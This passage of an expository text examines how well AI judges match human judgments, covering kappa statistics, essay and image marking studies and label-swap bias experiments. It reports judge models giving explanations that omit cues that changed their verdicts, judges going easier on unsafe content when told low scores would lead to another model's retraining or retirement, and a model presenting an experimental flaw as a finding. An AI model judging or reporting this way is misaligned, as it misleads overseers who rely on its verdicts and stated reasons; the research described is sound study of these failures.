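Averaging alone could also explain the clearer match, because a reputation that combines many people's opinions is a steadier measure than a word count from a single answer. The match might also reflect a liking for good models in general, because the reputations overlapped heavily, and a model that people thought helpful was usually one they thought factual too. Some of the match remained after the researchers removed the effect of general quality, with an average γ of 0.29, so participants' priorities do seem to contain some specific information.

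The third possibility is that people want different things at different times. In conversations about controversial topics, participants gave more weight to length and less to relevance, and punished refusals less. A single slider setting can't represent this variation, even if it is an accurate average.

All three could be true together, and none of them rules out limited self-knowledge. But they do show that a gap between stated and actual priorities isn't enough to prove that the raters lack self-knowledge. Like Sylvia with her stockings, they may be reporting an impression accurately and leaving out what caused it. The reasons they gave for particular choices are consistent with this. The more strongly people said they had chosen an answer because it was factual, the more factual they tended to rate it, but their reasons were only weakly related to the answer's measurable features. Both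 ratings came after the conversation, though, so some participants may have decided an answer was factual because they had already chosen it.

People were more informative when they talked about something concrete. At least 7% of participants asked for shorter answers, and at least 24% asked for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. The researchers learned nothing reliable from the sliders about the weight people gave length, apart from an unexpected link between wanting an AI to share one's values and caring less about length.

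Participants also differed in lasting ways, especially over length, but six conversations were too few to show how any one person judged. Estimates of a participant's weights from one half of their conversations were almost unrelated to estimates from the other half. A model that ignored personal differences put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order, and adding the best personal information improved this by 0.13 percentage points.

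None of this establishes that length itself caused the higher scores. Longer answers may have contained more useful content, and the study didn't measure whether the answers were true. The association was weaker, but still present, when the same model had written both answers. Length could be a legitimate ground for the scores, a shortcut or some of each, and only an experiment that changed the length but kept the content the same could distinguish these possibilities.

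A reward model that learns from scores like these gets the practice and prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for, but the feedback concerns which answer people preferred, not which was better. The developer can't tell from the raters' stated priorities whether the model will learn to favour long answers, because length wasn't among them. Neither the people who gave the verdicts the model learned from nor the people who collected them fully know the grounds for those verdicts.

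## Tests of how well models' judgments match human ones

A school can test a model's marking without knowing what the marks depend on. The usual method is to have experienced teachers mark the same essays without seeing the model's marks, then count how often the model and the teachers agree. The teachers' marks are an imperfect answer key because teachers also disagree with each other, so the school needs to measure that disagreement too.

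A tester can also give the model the same essay twice. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a study in which three leading models marked 761 psychology assignments, and gave the same or similar marks when the researchers repeated the exercise later. The models were far more consistent than the wine judges in the last section, but consistency is easy to get from software. Researchers can set a model to pick its most probable output each time, and it will then repeat its mistakes as well as its correct judgments. A harder test is to change something that shouldn't affect the mark, such as the wording of the instructions.

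The most independent check on a judgment is to compare it with what happens later. Results from a training school showed that Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates were almost worthless. A publisher could compare a model's ranking of manuscripts with their sales two years later. But sales also depend on publicity and luck, and the publisher never learns how the rejected books would have sold. For most essays and pictures, no later event shows whether a judgment was right, so testers usually measure agreement with human judgments instead.

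### How much agreement to expect

No More Marking, a company that has teachers and models choose the better of two pieces of writing, ran a trial with 5,251 first-year pupils at 44 secondary schools. Schools Week reports that the model's choices matched 81% of the teachers' 3,640 decisions. In the company's previous assessment of that age group, which only people judged, teachers agreed with each other 87% of the time.

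People often treat the second figure as a ceiling, on the grounds that a model can't be expected to agree with teachers more than they agree among themselves. In fact it can. Suppose every pair has a better essay, each teacher picks it with probability p, and the teachers' mistakes are independent. Two teachers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.87$$

which gives p ≈ 0.93. A model that was never wrong would therefore agree with a teacher 93% of the time, which is well above 87%. If the model is right with probability q, then 0.93q + 0.07(1 − q) = 0.81, and q is about 0.86. On these assumptions the model makes about twice as many mistakes as a teacher, although the two agreement rates look close.

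The assumptions are generous. Some pairs of essays are nearly equal in quality, and disagreements probably cluster there, where a mistake matters least. The two percentages also come from different pupils and different rounds of judging. The calculation still shows that a six-point gap in agreement can mean a larger gap in accuracy.

Agreement also varies by school subject. A Research Schools Network article about the same company's tool quotes 77% agreement in a history trial, compared with the 85% the company typically gets for writing. The article also claims that the AI was more consistent than human judgment, but its figures for English trials, 80–85% agreement for the AI and 85–90% for teachers, don't support this.

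Sometimes experts disagree so much that it is hard to tell how closely a model could be expected to match them. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares three examiners and three language models on 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, each marked out of 10. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement averaged 0.47 among the examiners and 0.71 among the models. But two of the examiners agreed with each other at 0.75, and the third lowered the average. Most of the difference between the panels came from three answers to a single question, where the marking rules gave no guidance. Without those three answers, the panels were about equally consistent.

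The models agreed with each other more than the human examiners did, but that doesn't mean they were better examiners. They could have read the law correctly, or similar training could have taught them the same reading. Where the rules don't say how to mark an answer, there may be no correct mark. A model's measured reliability on those three answers would then depend on which examiner the tester hired.

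### Allowing for luck

The 0-to-1 scale in the bar exam study corrects for agreement by chance, which matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. In an invented example, a moderator and a model each label 100 posts as harmful or harmless.

| | Moderator: harmful | Moderator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Model: harmful | 5 | 5 |
| Model: harmless | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 posts, which sounds good. But each of them calls 90% of posts harmless, so they would agree often even if they picked their ten harmful posts out of a hat. Both would say "harmless" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "harmful" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, for a total of 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

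$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A model that calls every post harmless would also agree with this moderator 90% of the time. Its chance agreement would be 90% too, so its kappa would be zero.

Essay marks have more than two values, and a miss by three marks is worse than a miss by one. Researchers therefore use a weighted version, in which the penalty for a disagreement is the square of its size:

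$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Weighted kappa compares the share of essays that receive each pair of marks, one from the model and one from the teacher, with the share expected by chance. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) finds that weighted kappa is the most common measure in the studies it reviews. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), people who run automated marking generally accept a value above 0.70 and regard one above 0.80 as strong.

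These thresholds are conventions, and kappa also depends on how common harmful posts are. Suppose the same invented model is used on a quieter website, where only 10 posts in 1,000 are harmful, and it still catches half of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1 harmless post in 18. Its agreement with the moderator rises to 94%, because there are more easy posts, while kappa falls to about 0.13, even though the model is exactly as good as before. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people and models assess students' research proposals, warns that chance-corrected measures can mislead when scores are heavily skewed, and reports both an uncorrected and a corrected measure of agreement. For a harm filter, a buyer learns more from the share of harmful posts it catches and the share of harmless posts it flags.

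### Essays

New Zealand uses an automated marker in a national writing assessment. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) independently checked this marker for the authority that runs the exam. Human markers who couldn't see the machine's scores marked 32,406 responses from the first round of 2026, giving each 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure.

The machine gave exactly the human score 79.6% of the time and came within one point 99.8% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a scale of 0 to 4, a machine that gave every response a 2 would be within one point on all but the 0s and 4s. Plain kappa was 0.53 and weighted kappa was 0.76. These figures all describe the same marks, so a supplier can make the machine look much better by choosing which one to advertise. When Dong and Darr added up the four scores, 84.5%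 of the machine's totals, out of 16, were within one point of the human totals, with a weighted kappa of 0.87.

This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can mark writing dependably in real use. The sample was very large, the human marking was blind, and the reviewers found no substantial differences in agreement between demographic groups. They warn, however, that the authority had picked the responses for quality control, choosing those on which the machine had low confidence, some that had scored 1 or 4, and those near the pass mark. Hard cases lower agreement, but extra 1s and 4s spread the scores out, which tends to raise weighted kappa, so these figures don't measure how well the machine marked ordinary scripts.

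The machine did worst on accuracy (grammar, spelling and punctuation), where one might have expected a computer to do best. It also distinguished less sharply than people between content, language and structure. A marker would produce the same pattern if it formed one overall impression of a piece and applied it to all three headings, or if it responded to length. We can't tell which explanation is right from the machine's agreement with people.

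The study of university assignments had less encouraging results. Corsi and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on work that 125 students had submitted for their degrees. They compared the models' marks with the official ones, which were out of 100 and had been through the university's usual moderation. They tried various prompts, from a single sentence to a full marking scheme with the expected spread of marks, and kept the best prompt for each model.

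They then counted how often the models put an assignment in the right degree class, out of five including a fail. The models did so 63% of the time for Cambridge, 53% for Nottingham and 35% for Manchester Metropolitan. Cambridge's marks were also the most tightly bunched and Manchester Metropolitan's the most spread out, which the researchers suspect explains much of the difference. The main fault of all three models supports this explanation, because they pulled marks towards the middle. They took several points off an essay that people gave 75 and added several to one that people gave 50. Marking this way will look accurate wherever most of the students are average.

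This is the same problem as the moderator's 90%, and it matters in practice because the models were least accurate around the boundaries that decide who gets a first and who fails. The reported rates may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used 153 of the assignments to choose the prompts and then included those assignments in the final analysis. Developers have released stronger models since April 2026, though, and these may not mark in the same way.

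The University of Cambridge quotes one of the researchers, Alexandru Marcoci, as saying that human assessors judge each essay on its own merits while AI marks "are based on statistical predictions". The study can't establish this because it compared the marks rather than how they were reached, and a cautious person could also give middling marks. The models' marks rose more steeply than the human ones with length, range of vocabulary and complexity of sentences, which is a better clue to how the models mark. But this is a correlation, and the experiments in the next section are needed to find out whether those cues affect the marks.

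The models' marks were much closer to one another than to the human marks. Averaging three models would remove only the errors they don't share, much as Goldberg's formula averaged out the inconsistency of clinicians. A university that did this would still be left with the largest error, because the models shared it.

### Models that judge their own work

In most of these tests, the model judged work by people, but models now often judge the work of other models, and sometimes their own.

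The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing charts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the graders use the same lists of requirements they would apply to an employee, so a score of 100% means the group could hand the task over to a model. In a follow-up a month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of six models met that standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

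Epoch's staff both set the standard for "better" here and produced the human work, so some of the gap could be house style. That seems unlikely to account for all of it. In the October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a text limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, and then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing, which would be a mistake under any house style. A model that misses such a flaw while doing the work may well miss it while grading too.

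A model might prefer its own work to human work because it recognises and favours its own style. It might also apply the same idea of quality when it writes and when it judges, so its own work comes close to its ideal. Or it might miss what makes the human work better. Using another company's model as the judge would help with the first problem and perhaps the second, but not with the third if all current models miss the same things.

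Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, in 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce it and could make it worse. A school whose model agrees well with teachers on pupils' essays therefore has little idea how the model will treat essays it wrote itself, which some pupils will submit.

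OpenAI found a smaller gap in GDPval, its test of models on professional tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI does not consider the grader a full substitute for human experts.

### Pictures

Tests with pictures usually measure whether a model's ratings rise and fall with people's. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) asked six models to rate the creativity of pictures in two sets from 1 to 5, without giving them examples of human ratings. Creativity, like beauty, has no independent fact behind it, and the standard was the judgment of trained raters.

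The first set had 992 images that people had made by giving a few words to an image generator. Correlations between the models' ratings and the average of three raters' ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.68. The second set had 1,500 sketches that people had made by completing an unfinished shape, and the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.68. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best on both sets.

Gemini's correlation of 0.68 with the three raters' average probably understates its agreement with a large crowd, because the average of three raters is a noisy measure of what the crowd would say. Orwig and Beaty give the reliability of the ratings as 0.66, where 1 would mean that the raters' disagreements added no noise. If that figure applies to the average of the three, a model that predicted the crowd perfectly would still correlate with these raters at only √0.66, or about 0.81. Gemini's correlation with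 the crowd would then be about 0.68/0.81 = 0.84. If the figure describes a single rater, the limit is about 0.92 and Gemini's correlation with the crowd would be about 0.74.

Part of the agreement between models and people on the sketches may come from both rewarding busy drawings. Orwig and Beaty measured "edge density", the share of a picture's pixels that lie on a sharp change of brightness. This crude measure of how much someone has drawn correlated at 0.64 with the human ratings of the sketches, higher than five of the six models' ratings did. When the researchers controlled for edge density, Gemini's correlation fell to 0.56, and that of GPT-5.4 Mini, the weakest model, fell from 0.29 to 0.17. Gemini evidently responded to something else as well, but the study doesn't identify it. On the generated images, edge density hardly mattered.

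Correlation also doesn't measure whether the models' ratings are higher or lower overall than people's. People gave the generated images an average of 2.39, while the models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63. For the sketches, people averaged 2.95 and the models 1.79 to 2.19. Orwig and Beaty conclude that the models prefer AI-generated images. The two sets had different raters and scoring methods, so they can only be compared loosely, but it is hard to explain by the raters alone why all six models rated the generated images higher than people did and the sketches lower. The correlations don't test how well the models would choose between a sketch and a polished image.

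Orwig and Beaty then had three of the models reason step by step before rating, which did not bring the ratings any closer to people's. To test whether the reasoning reflected the evaluation, they removed the digits from it and had another model guess the rating from the text alone. They argue that if the reasoning were only a rationalisation, the guesses would be unrelated to the ratings. This doesn't follow, because a model whose rating was already fixed at 5 would write a paragraph of praise, and a reader could guess the 5 from that. The test can therefore show that the stated reasons match the rating, but not that they produced it.

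In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) tried to predict how individuals would rate photographs, rather than the average rating. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs for beauty from 1 to 5. A language model interviewed them about their tastes, and a system combined each person's interview with 255 of that person's ratings to predict the other 45.

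The system's predictions were off by 0.549 points on average. Other participants, who had studied the same ratings and a summary of the interview, predicted less accurately. The system's error was also smaller than the difference between a person's first ratings and the ratings the same person gave later. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's preferences at a given moment better than that person's future self does.

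A steady prediction can beat a person's second rating without any deeper knowledge of their taste, which may explain the result. Suppose a photograph is worth about 3.5 to someone, who rates it 3 one week and 4 the next. A prediction of 3.5 is off by half a point both times, while the two ratings differ by a whole point. The interview also seems to have added little, because a conventional image-recognition network trained on the same person's ratings had an error of 0.561, only slightly larger. The study does show that people's ratings are an unreliable standard even for their own preferences, and a model can't be expected to predict the part of a rating that changes from week to week.

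### Harm, and mistakes too rare to see

A filter that lets through instructions for making a poison may do a great deal of damage, unlike a model that rates a sketch too low. The filter's owner therefore cares less about its average agreement with experts than about a few terrible mistakes, which are the hardest to find by testing.

Suppose experts label n posts, the filter gives the right verdict on every one, and the posts are independent of each other. If the filter's true error rate is p, the probability of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we look for the p that would produce it only 5% of the time:

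$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the filter judges 3,000 posts without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. If people use it a million times a day, it could give anywhere from zero to 1,000 wrong verdicts daily. To lower that upper limit to one a day, the owner would need to test the filter against three million expert labels and find no mistakes.

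Even this is optimistic about the errors that matter, which are the harmful posts a filter misses. If 1 post in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 contains about three harmful posts, and a filter that called everything harmless would get only those three wrong. Catching all three is also weak evidence that a filter works. The same calculation, done exactly because it now covers only three posts, gives an upper limit of 63% on the share of harmful posts missed, so the filter might still miss 630 of the thousand that arrive each day.

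Testers can avoid this problem by deliberately collecting 3,000 harmful posts. The limit then applies to harmful posts like the ones they collected. But if they produce the posts by rewording 100 originals, they have something closer to 100 independent cases, and the limit is near 3%. People trying to get past a filter also don't behave like a random sample. They try different wordings until one works, then share it.

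If the filter makes a mistake and its developers correct it, they need new posts for the next test. A clean result on the same 3,000 would no longer support the limit, because they have fitted the filter to those posts. The labels also have to be more accurate than the filter. Experts who mislabel 1 post in 100 can't confirm an error rate of 1 in 1,000, since most of their disagreements with the filter will be their own mistakes. Doctors can probably settle the label for an insulin hoax, but moderators may never agree closely enough on a cruel joke about a religious group for a rate of 1 in 1,000 to mean anything.

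### When people and models make the same mistake

A larger sample reduces the effect of luck, but not of a bias that the model shares with the people it is tested against. No More Marking's largest comparison covers 133,983 decisions by teachers on about 70,000 pieces of writing, which is enough to measure agreement very precisely. Suppose that in a tenth of such pairs the shorter piece is better, but the teachers and the model always pick the longer one. Their wrong verdicts on those pairs would all count as agreement. The teachers would also agree with each other about those pairs, so the ceiling would rise too, and the earlier estimate that a teacher is right 93% of the time would be too high. A model trained on ratings like those in the last section could easily learn such a bias.

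Testers can sometimes expose a bias shared by human and model judges by giving them different information. In No More Marking's trials, teachers saw pupils' handwriting while the AI worked from a typed transcription. The Research Schools Network reports that the biggest errors came from people's reactions to handwriting, so disagreement with the teachers counted in the model's favour. If the model had been shown the handwriting and had learned to mark down untidy work, it might have agreed with teachers more but marked less accurately.

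A judge that matches people's judgments on one set of cases may also not match them on another, as the three universities' results showed. The cases can change even when a single user keeps the same judge. The Center for AI Safety calibrated a judge on older models' freelance work, then used it on newer models. The judge ranked the newer models in roughly the right order but passed more than twice as much of their work as people did.

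## Experiments that change one feature and watch the verdict

In the study of university assignments, the models tended to give longer essays higher marks, but the longer essays may also have been better. To find out whether length itself raised the marks, a tester would have to lengthen an essay without making it better or worse, which is hard because extra words add content. The effect of an author label is easier to test. A tester can give a model two essays, say that a professor wrote the first and a pupil wrote the second, then swap the labels and ask again. Only the labels have changed, so if the verdicts change more often than they would by chance, the label is one of their grounds.

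### Measuring how far a label moves a verdict

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this experiment on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and 100 pairs of short stories. They added two sentences to each pair, for example one dating the first response to 2025 and one dating the second to 1950. The model had to pick the better response and give a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the dates, left the responses where they were, and asked again.

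They define the *verdict shift rate* as the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap. Their tables actually report a difference between two rates:

$$\text{shift} = \Pr(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{first is "new"}) - \Pr(\text{first chosen} \mid \text{first is "old"})$$

GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 of the 100 factual pairs when the label was 2025, and in 42 when it was 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. At least 30 verdicts therefore changed, but there could be more. If 35 moved towards the newer label and 5 moved away from it, 40 changed. Verdicts could also change in both directions and cancel out, leaving a shift of zero.

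The *cue acknowledgment rate* measures how often the model admits to using the label:

$$\text{acknowledgment} = \frac{\text{explanations that give the label as a reason}}{\text{all explanations}}$$

GPT-4o wrote 200 explanations in the date experiment on factual answers, and none mentioned the date. The rate of mention was zero for every label, both models, and both answers and stories. The explanations were about qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

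Some of these omissions are unsurprising. The researchers asked for only a brief reason, and the output format put the verdict before it. Most of the verdicts apparently didn't depend on the date, so an honest judge wouldn't have cited it 200 times. But at least 30 pairs of verdicts did depend on it, and a reader couldn't have learned that from the explanations.

The smaller shifts are weaker evidence. Marioriyad and colleagues report that the models ranked sources in the order expert, human, AI, unknown. The top of this ranking is fairly secure, because GPT-4o favoured factual answers labelled "expert" over those labelled "unknown source" by 18 points. The gap between AI and unknown was only 4 or 5 points in each of the four comparisons. Even if exactly five verdicts changed and all moved the same way, chance alone would produce that agreement about 6% of the time. However, the four comparisons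 agree, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

GPT-4o also chose the first story most of the time whatever the dates were, 77 times with one labelling and 61 with the other. The order may have influenced it, or the better stories may have happened to come first. The researchers never swapped the order of the stories, so their design can't separate these explanations.

### Which labels mattered

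In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with six judges and added labels for the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. The table gives the shifts for stories in percentage points. A negative number means the judge favoured the second label in the heading.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated | Old over young | Male over female | Black over white |
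|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 19 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 35 | 31 | −3 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 74 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 65 | 29 | −6 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 46 | 15 | −2 | 8 |

When the researchers moved the "educated" label from one story to the other, Qwen changed its choice in at least 74 of 100 pairs, so its verdicts on those stories depended mostly on the label. Gender made no consistent difference, with shifts between −6 and +4 across stories and factual answers. The researchers also treat ethnicity as having no effect. That fits the factual answers, but on stories no judge favoured the "white" label and three favoured the "Black" one by at least 5 points, so a small effect seems possible.

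Labelling a response as written by a human or an AI had a modest effect. GPT-4o favoured the human label by 6 points on factual answers and 16 on stories. Models often favour their own writing when they aren't told who wrote it, but here the AI label counted against a response, so a model's preference for a style can evidently conflict with its preference for a label.

Education and age mattered more for fiction. Education produced an average shift of about 31 points on factual answers and 41 on stories, and age produced shifts of 13 and 18. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on labels when the criteria are open-ended. The date doesn't fit this pattern. All the judges except Claude 3 Haiku, five of the six, shifted less on stories than on factual answers. A date is some evidence about a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, but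 it is little evidence of whether a story is good.

Judges rarely mentioned the labels when they judged stories, with a highest rate of 13%, for Qwen and education. On factual answers, Qwen cited the author's education in 76% of its explanations and Gemma in 58%, while none of the other four judges exceeded 7%. Citing the label didn't prevent it from affecting their verdicts, which shifted by 51 points for Qwen and 36 for Gemma.

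Qwen also cited ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, although swapping the labels shifted those verdicts by only 3 points. An explanation can therefore omit a label that changed the verdict, or cite one that made little difference. A model's explanations may be reasons that sound suitable, like those the shoppers gave for choosing between identical stockings. Swapping the label is a better way to find out whether an author's education affects a model's marks than reading the explanations.

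### Mistakes about harm and code

A shifted verdict may matter more in a harm filter, where it can let dangerous content through, than in a choice between two decent stories. *Context Over Content* reports 18,240 judgments in which researchers varied what they told three models about the consequences of a low score. The models became more lenient when they read that low scores would lead developers to retrain or retire the model under evaluation. Their detection of unsafe content fell by up to 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%. The reasoning models never mentioned the consequences in their reasoning. The leniency is hard to defend as good judgment, because the consequences have no bearing on whether a text is unsafe.

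Code gives testers a firmer standard, because a program can be correct or faulty. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard kept the code the same and changed one cue in the judging prompt. Several cues raised the judges' accuracy when the cue favoured the correct program and lowered it when the cue favoured the faulty one. When a GPT-based judge compared software tests, distracting material in the prompt cut its accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. A benchmark whose cues usually favour the right answer can therefore make a judge look more reliable than it is.

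### Automating the search

In these experiments the researchers chose the cues, so they could find only effects they already suspected. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that proposes the cues as well as testing them. It looks for *unverbalized biases*, their term for features that systematically change a model's decisions but that its reasoning rarely cites. They use "bias" for any such effect, fair or unfair.

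The program starts with a set of cases, such as 2,500 loan applications, and sorts them into ten groups of similar applications. It shows three from each group to a language model, which proposes features that might affect a decision. This model never sees the decisions of the model under test. For each feature, the language model also writes instructions for adding it to an application and for removing it, and a guide to recognising when someone cites it as a reason.

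The program follows those instructions to make two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. Another model checks whether the two versions differ in any other way. This check eliminated 42% of the proposed features. The program also drops a feature if the tested model already cites it in more than 30% of its reasoning about the original applications.

The tested model then decides on both versions. Suppose it approves b applications only when they have the feature, and c applications only when they don't. The other applications, where the decision stays the same, are no evidence of an effect. McNemar's test asks whether b and c differ by more than luck would explain, and in its usual approximate form it calculates

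$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If b is 60 and c is 30, the result is 10, and luck alone would produce a value that high about 0.16% of the time. This would be convincing if the program had tested only one feature. But testing 50 features at the usual 5% level would produce two or three false alarms on average. The program therefore divides the 5% by the number of features, which sets a limit of 0.1% for each one, and this feature fails because 0.16% is above that limit.

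The program also reads the model's reasoning in the cases where the decision changed. If the model cites the feature in more than 30% of them, the program drops the feature, because the bias is not hidden. This is a better check than an acknowledgment rate over all explanations, since it covers only the cases where the feature seems to have mattered. To save money, the program begins with about 200 applications, doubles the sample at each stage, and drops features that are unlikely to reach significance. Checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive, so the program requires much stronger evidence at the early stages.

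Arcuschin and colleagues ran the program on seven models and three tasks: choosing job applicants to interview, approving loans and admitting students. In the interview task, it found hidden effects favouring women in five of the seven models, and effects favouring applicants with Black-sounding names in five. Earlier researchers had found both by hand in the same CVs. The program also found effects that nobody had listed in advance. Signs of good English raised one model's loan approvals by 4.8 points, and a formal tone raised them by 4.4. Another model favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages.

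In one pair of loan applications, only a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation sounds sensible on its own. Across all 2,500 applications, a minority religion raised approvals by 3.7 points, and the model cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

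To check the program, the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features. The program detected 34 of these 40 planted biases and correctly ignored another 40 that the model was told to state openly. The model that looks for citations agreed with human readers 84% of the time, and its mistakes mostly caused the program to miss hidden biases rather than report false ones. But a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the size of any single effect is uncertain.

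The program reported few hidden biases in Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because that model often discussed applicants' backgrounds. Arcuschin and colleagues call it the most transparent of the seven models. This seems generous, because Grok's reasoning about loans often mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, and the program counts that as citing it. If the background affected the decision anyway, the reasoning was false, which is worse than not mentioning the background.

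### Are judges that give no reasons more biased?

A judge that outputs only a verdict can't mislead anyone with a false explanation, but its verdicts might depend more on irrelevant cues. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff compared seven language-model judges with eight *typed decision models*. A typed decision model receives a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose.

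The researchers gave all 15 judges pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, then changed one thing at a time. They tested nine biases, including the order of the answers, padding, invented citations, emotional tone and a claim that most people prefer the worse answer. With three tests of their own, this made twelve tests and 13,251 altered prompts. They also sent each original prompt twice, because some judges change their minds for no reason. Their main measure subtracts these random changes:

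$$\text{excess} = \text{share of verdicts changed by the cue} - \text{share changed by asking again}$$

Swapping the order of the answers changed 26 of every 100 GPT-4o verdicts, while repeating the same prompt changed about 5, so the swap caused an excess of 21 per 100. The researchers counted an effect as a bias only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely above 5 per 100.

| What the researchers changed | Eight decision models | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o | Five language models from 2026 |
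|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 8 to 24 | 37, 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 3 to 27 | 15, 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Emotional tone on either answer | 24 to 39 | 17, 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 8 to 38 | 7, 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Padding on the better answer | 2 to 14 | 7, 4 | 10 to 19 |

The decision models were biased in an average of 5.5 of the twelve tests, compared with 4 for the language models from 2026. Averaged over all the tests, a typical decision model changed 11.5 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, and a typical 2026 language model changed 9.7. So the judges without reasons were slightly more biased. Most of the gap came from order and claimed majorities, while padding affected the 2026 language models more.

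The missing explanation may not be the cause. Two of the decision models are retrained versions of Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the language-model judges. A claimed majority changed 6 of every 100 verdicts for Qwen, compared with 26 and 27 for the retrained versions. But the retrained versions also differed from Qwen in their training, the form of the request and how the verdict was read out, and Lukassen and colleagues say that their design can't separate these causes. The two kinds of judge also tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts.

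Tests of image judges allow a closer comparison, because some models can run with or without step-by-step reasoning. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had models score answers to questions about a picture, then replaced the picture with a black rectangle. A good judge should change its score, since it can no longer check the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its scores by an average of 68% of the maximum possible drop when it reasoned first, and by 54% when it didn't. Reasoning also improved the average result over nine such tests for the other Claude models and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 19% of the maximum on the black-rectangle test, even though it reasoned at its highest setting.

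Reasoning may therefore improve a model's verdict even if the written reasons omit something that influenced it, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a reward model that outputs only a score were both highly susceptible to several of the twelve biases tested.

Some effects appear in the decision models' probabilities but not in their verdicts. In the tests of order, tone, claimed majorities and citations on the worse answer, on about a fifth of the prompts a typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 while its verdict stayed the same. A count of changed verdicts would miss this bias, but a developer who used the probabilities as rewards in training would pass it on to the next model.

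For most cues, low confidence was a useful warning that a verdict might change. Verdicts that the decision models gave with a probability below 0.6 changed about 30% of the time, compared with 3% for those above 0.9. But adding an emotional tone or an invented citation to the better answer overturned even confident verdicts.

### Which shifts are mistakes?

The padding results show how quickly knowledge about a judge goes out of date. Padding the better answer raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 86% to 95%, because it favoured length, but lowered a typical 2026 language model's accuracy from 97% to 85%. A school that had read that models favour long essays and lowered those essays' marks to compensate would now be making the error worse.

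The newer models may have been right, though, since padding may have made the better answer worse. Lukassen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about citations. Their citations were invented, some implausibly, and a careful reader might well trust an answer less for containing one. The test would need to be repeated with real citations to show whether the models penalize those too.

The same doubt applies to the most dramatic result, in which giving the better answer an emotional tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The two original answers were both correct and differed mainly in clarity. A language model rewrote the better one to sound sad, angry, fearful or cheerful, and may have made it less clear. If so, some of the decision model's apparent errors were correct judgments, because the rewritten answer was now the worse one. Checking this would require people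 to judge the rewritten pairs.

These experiments can show that a verdict depends partly on a feature, but not whether it should. For example, a formal tone is probably irrelevant to whether someone will repay a loan, but it may matter to whether they can write letters for a law firm.

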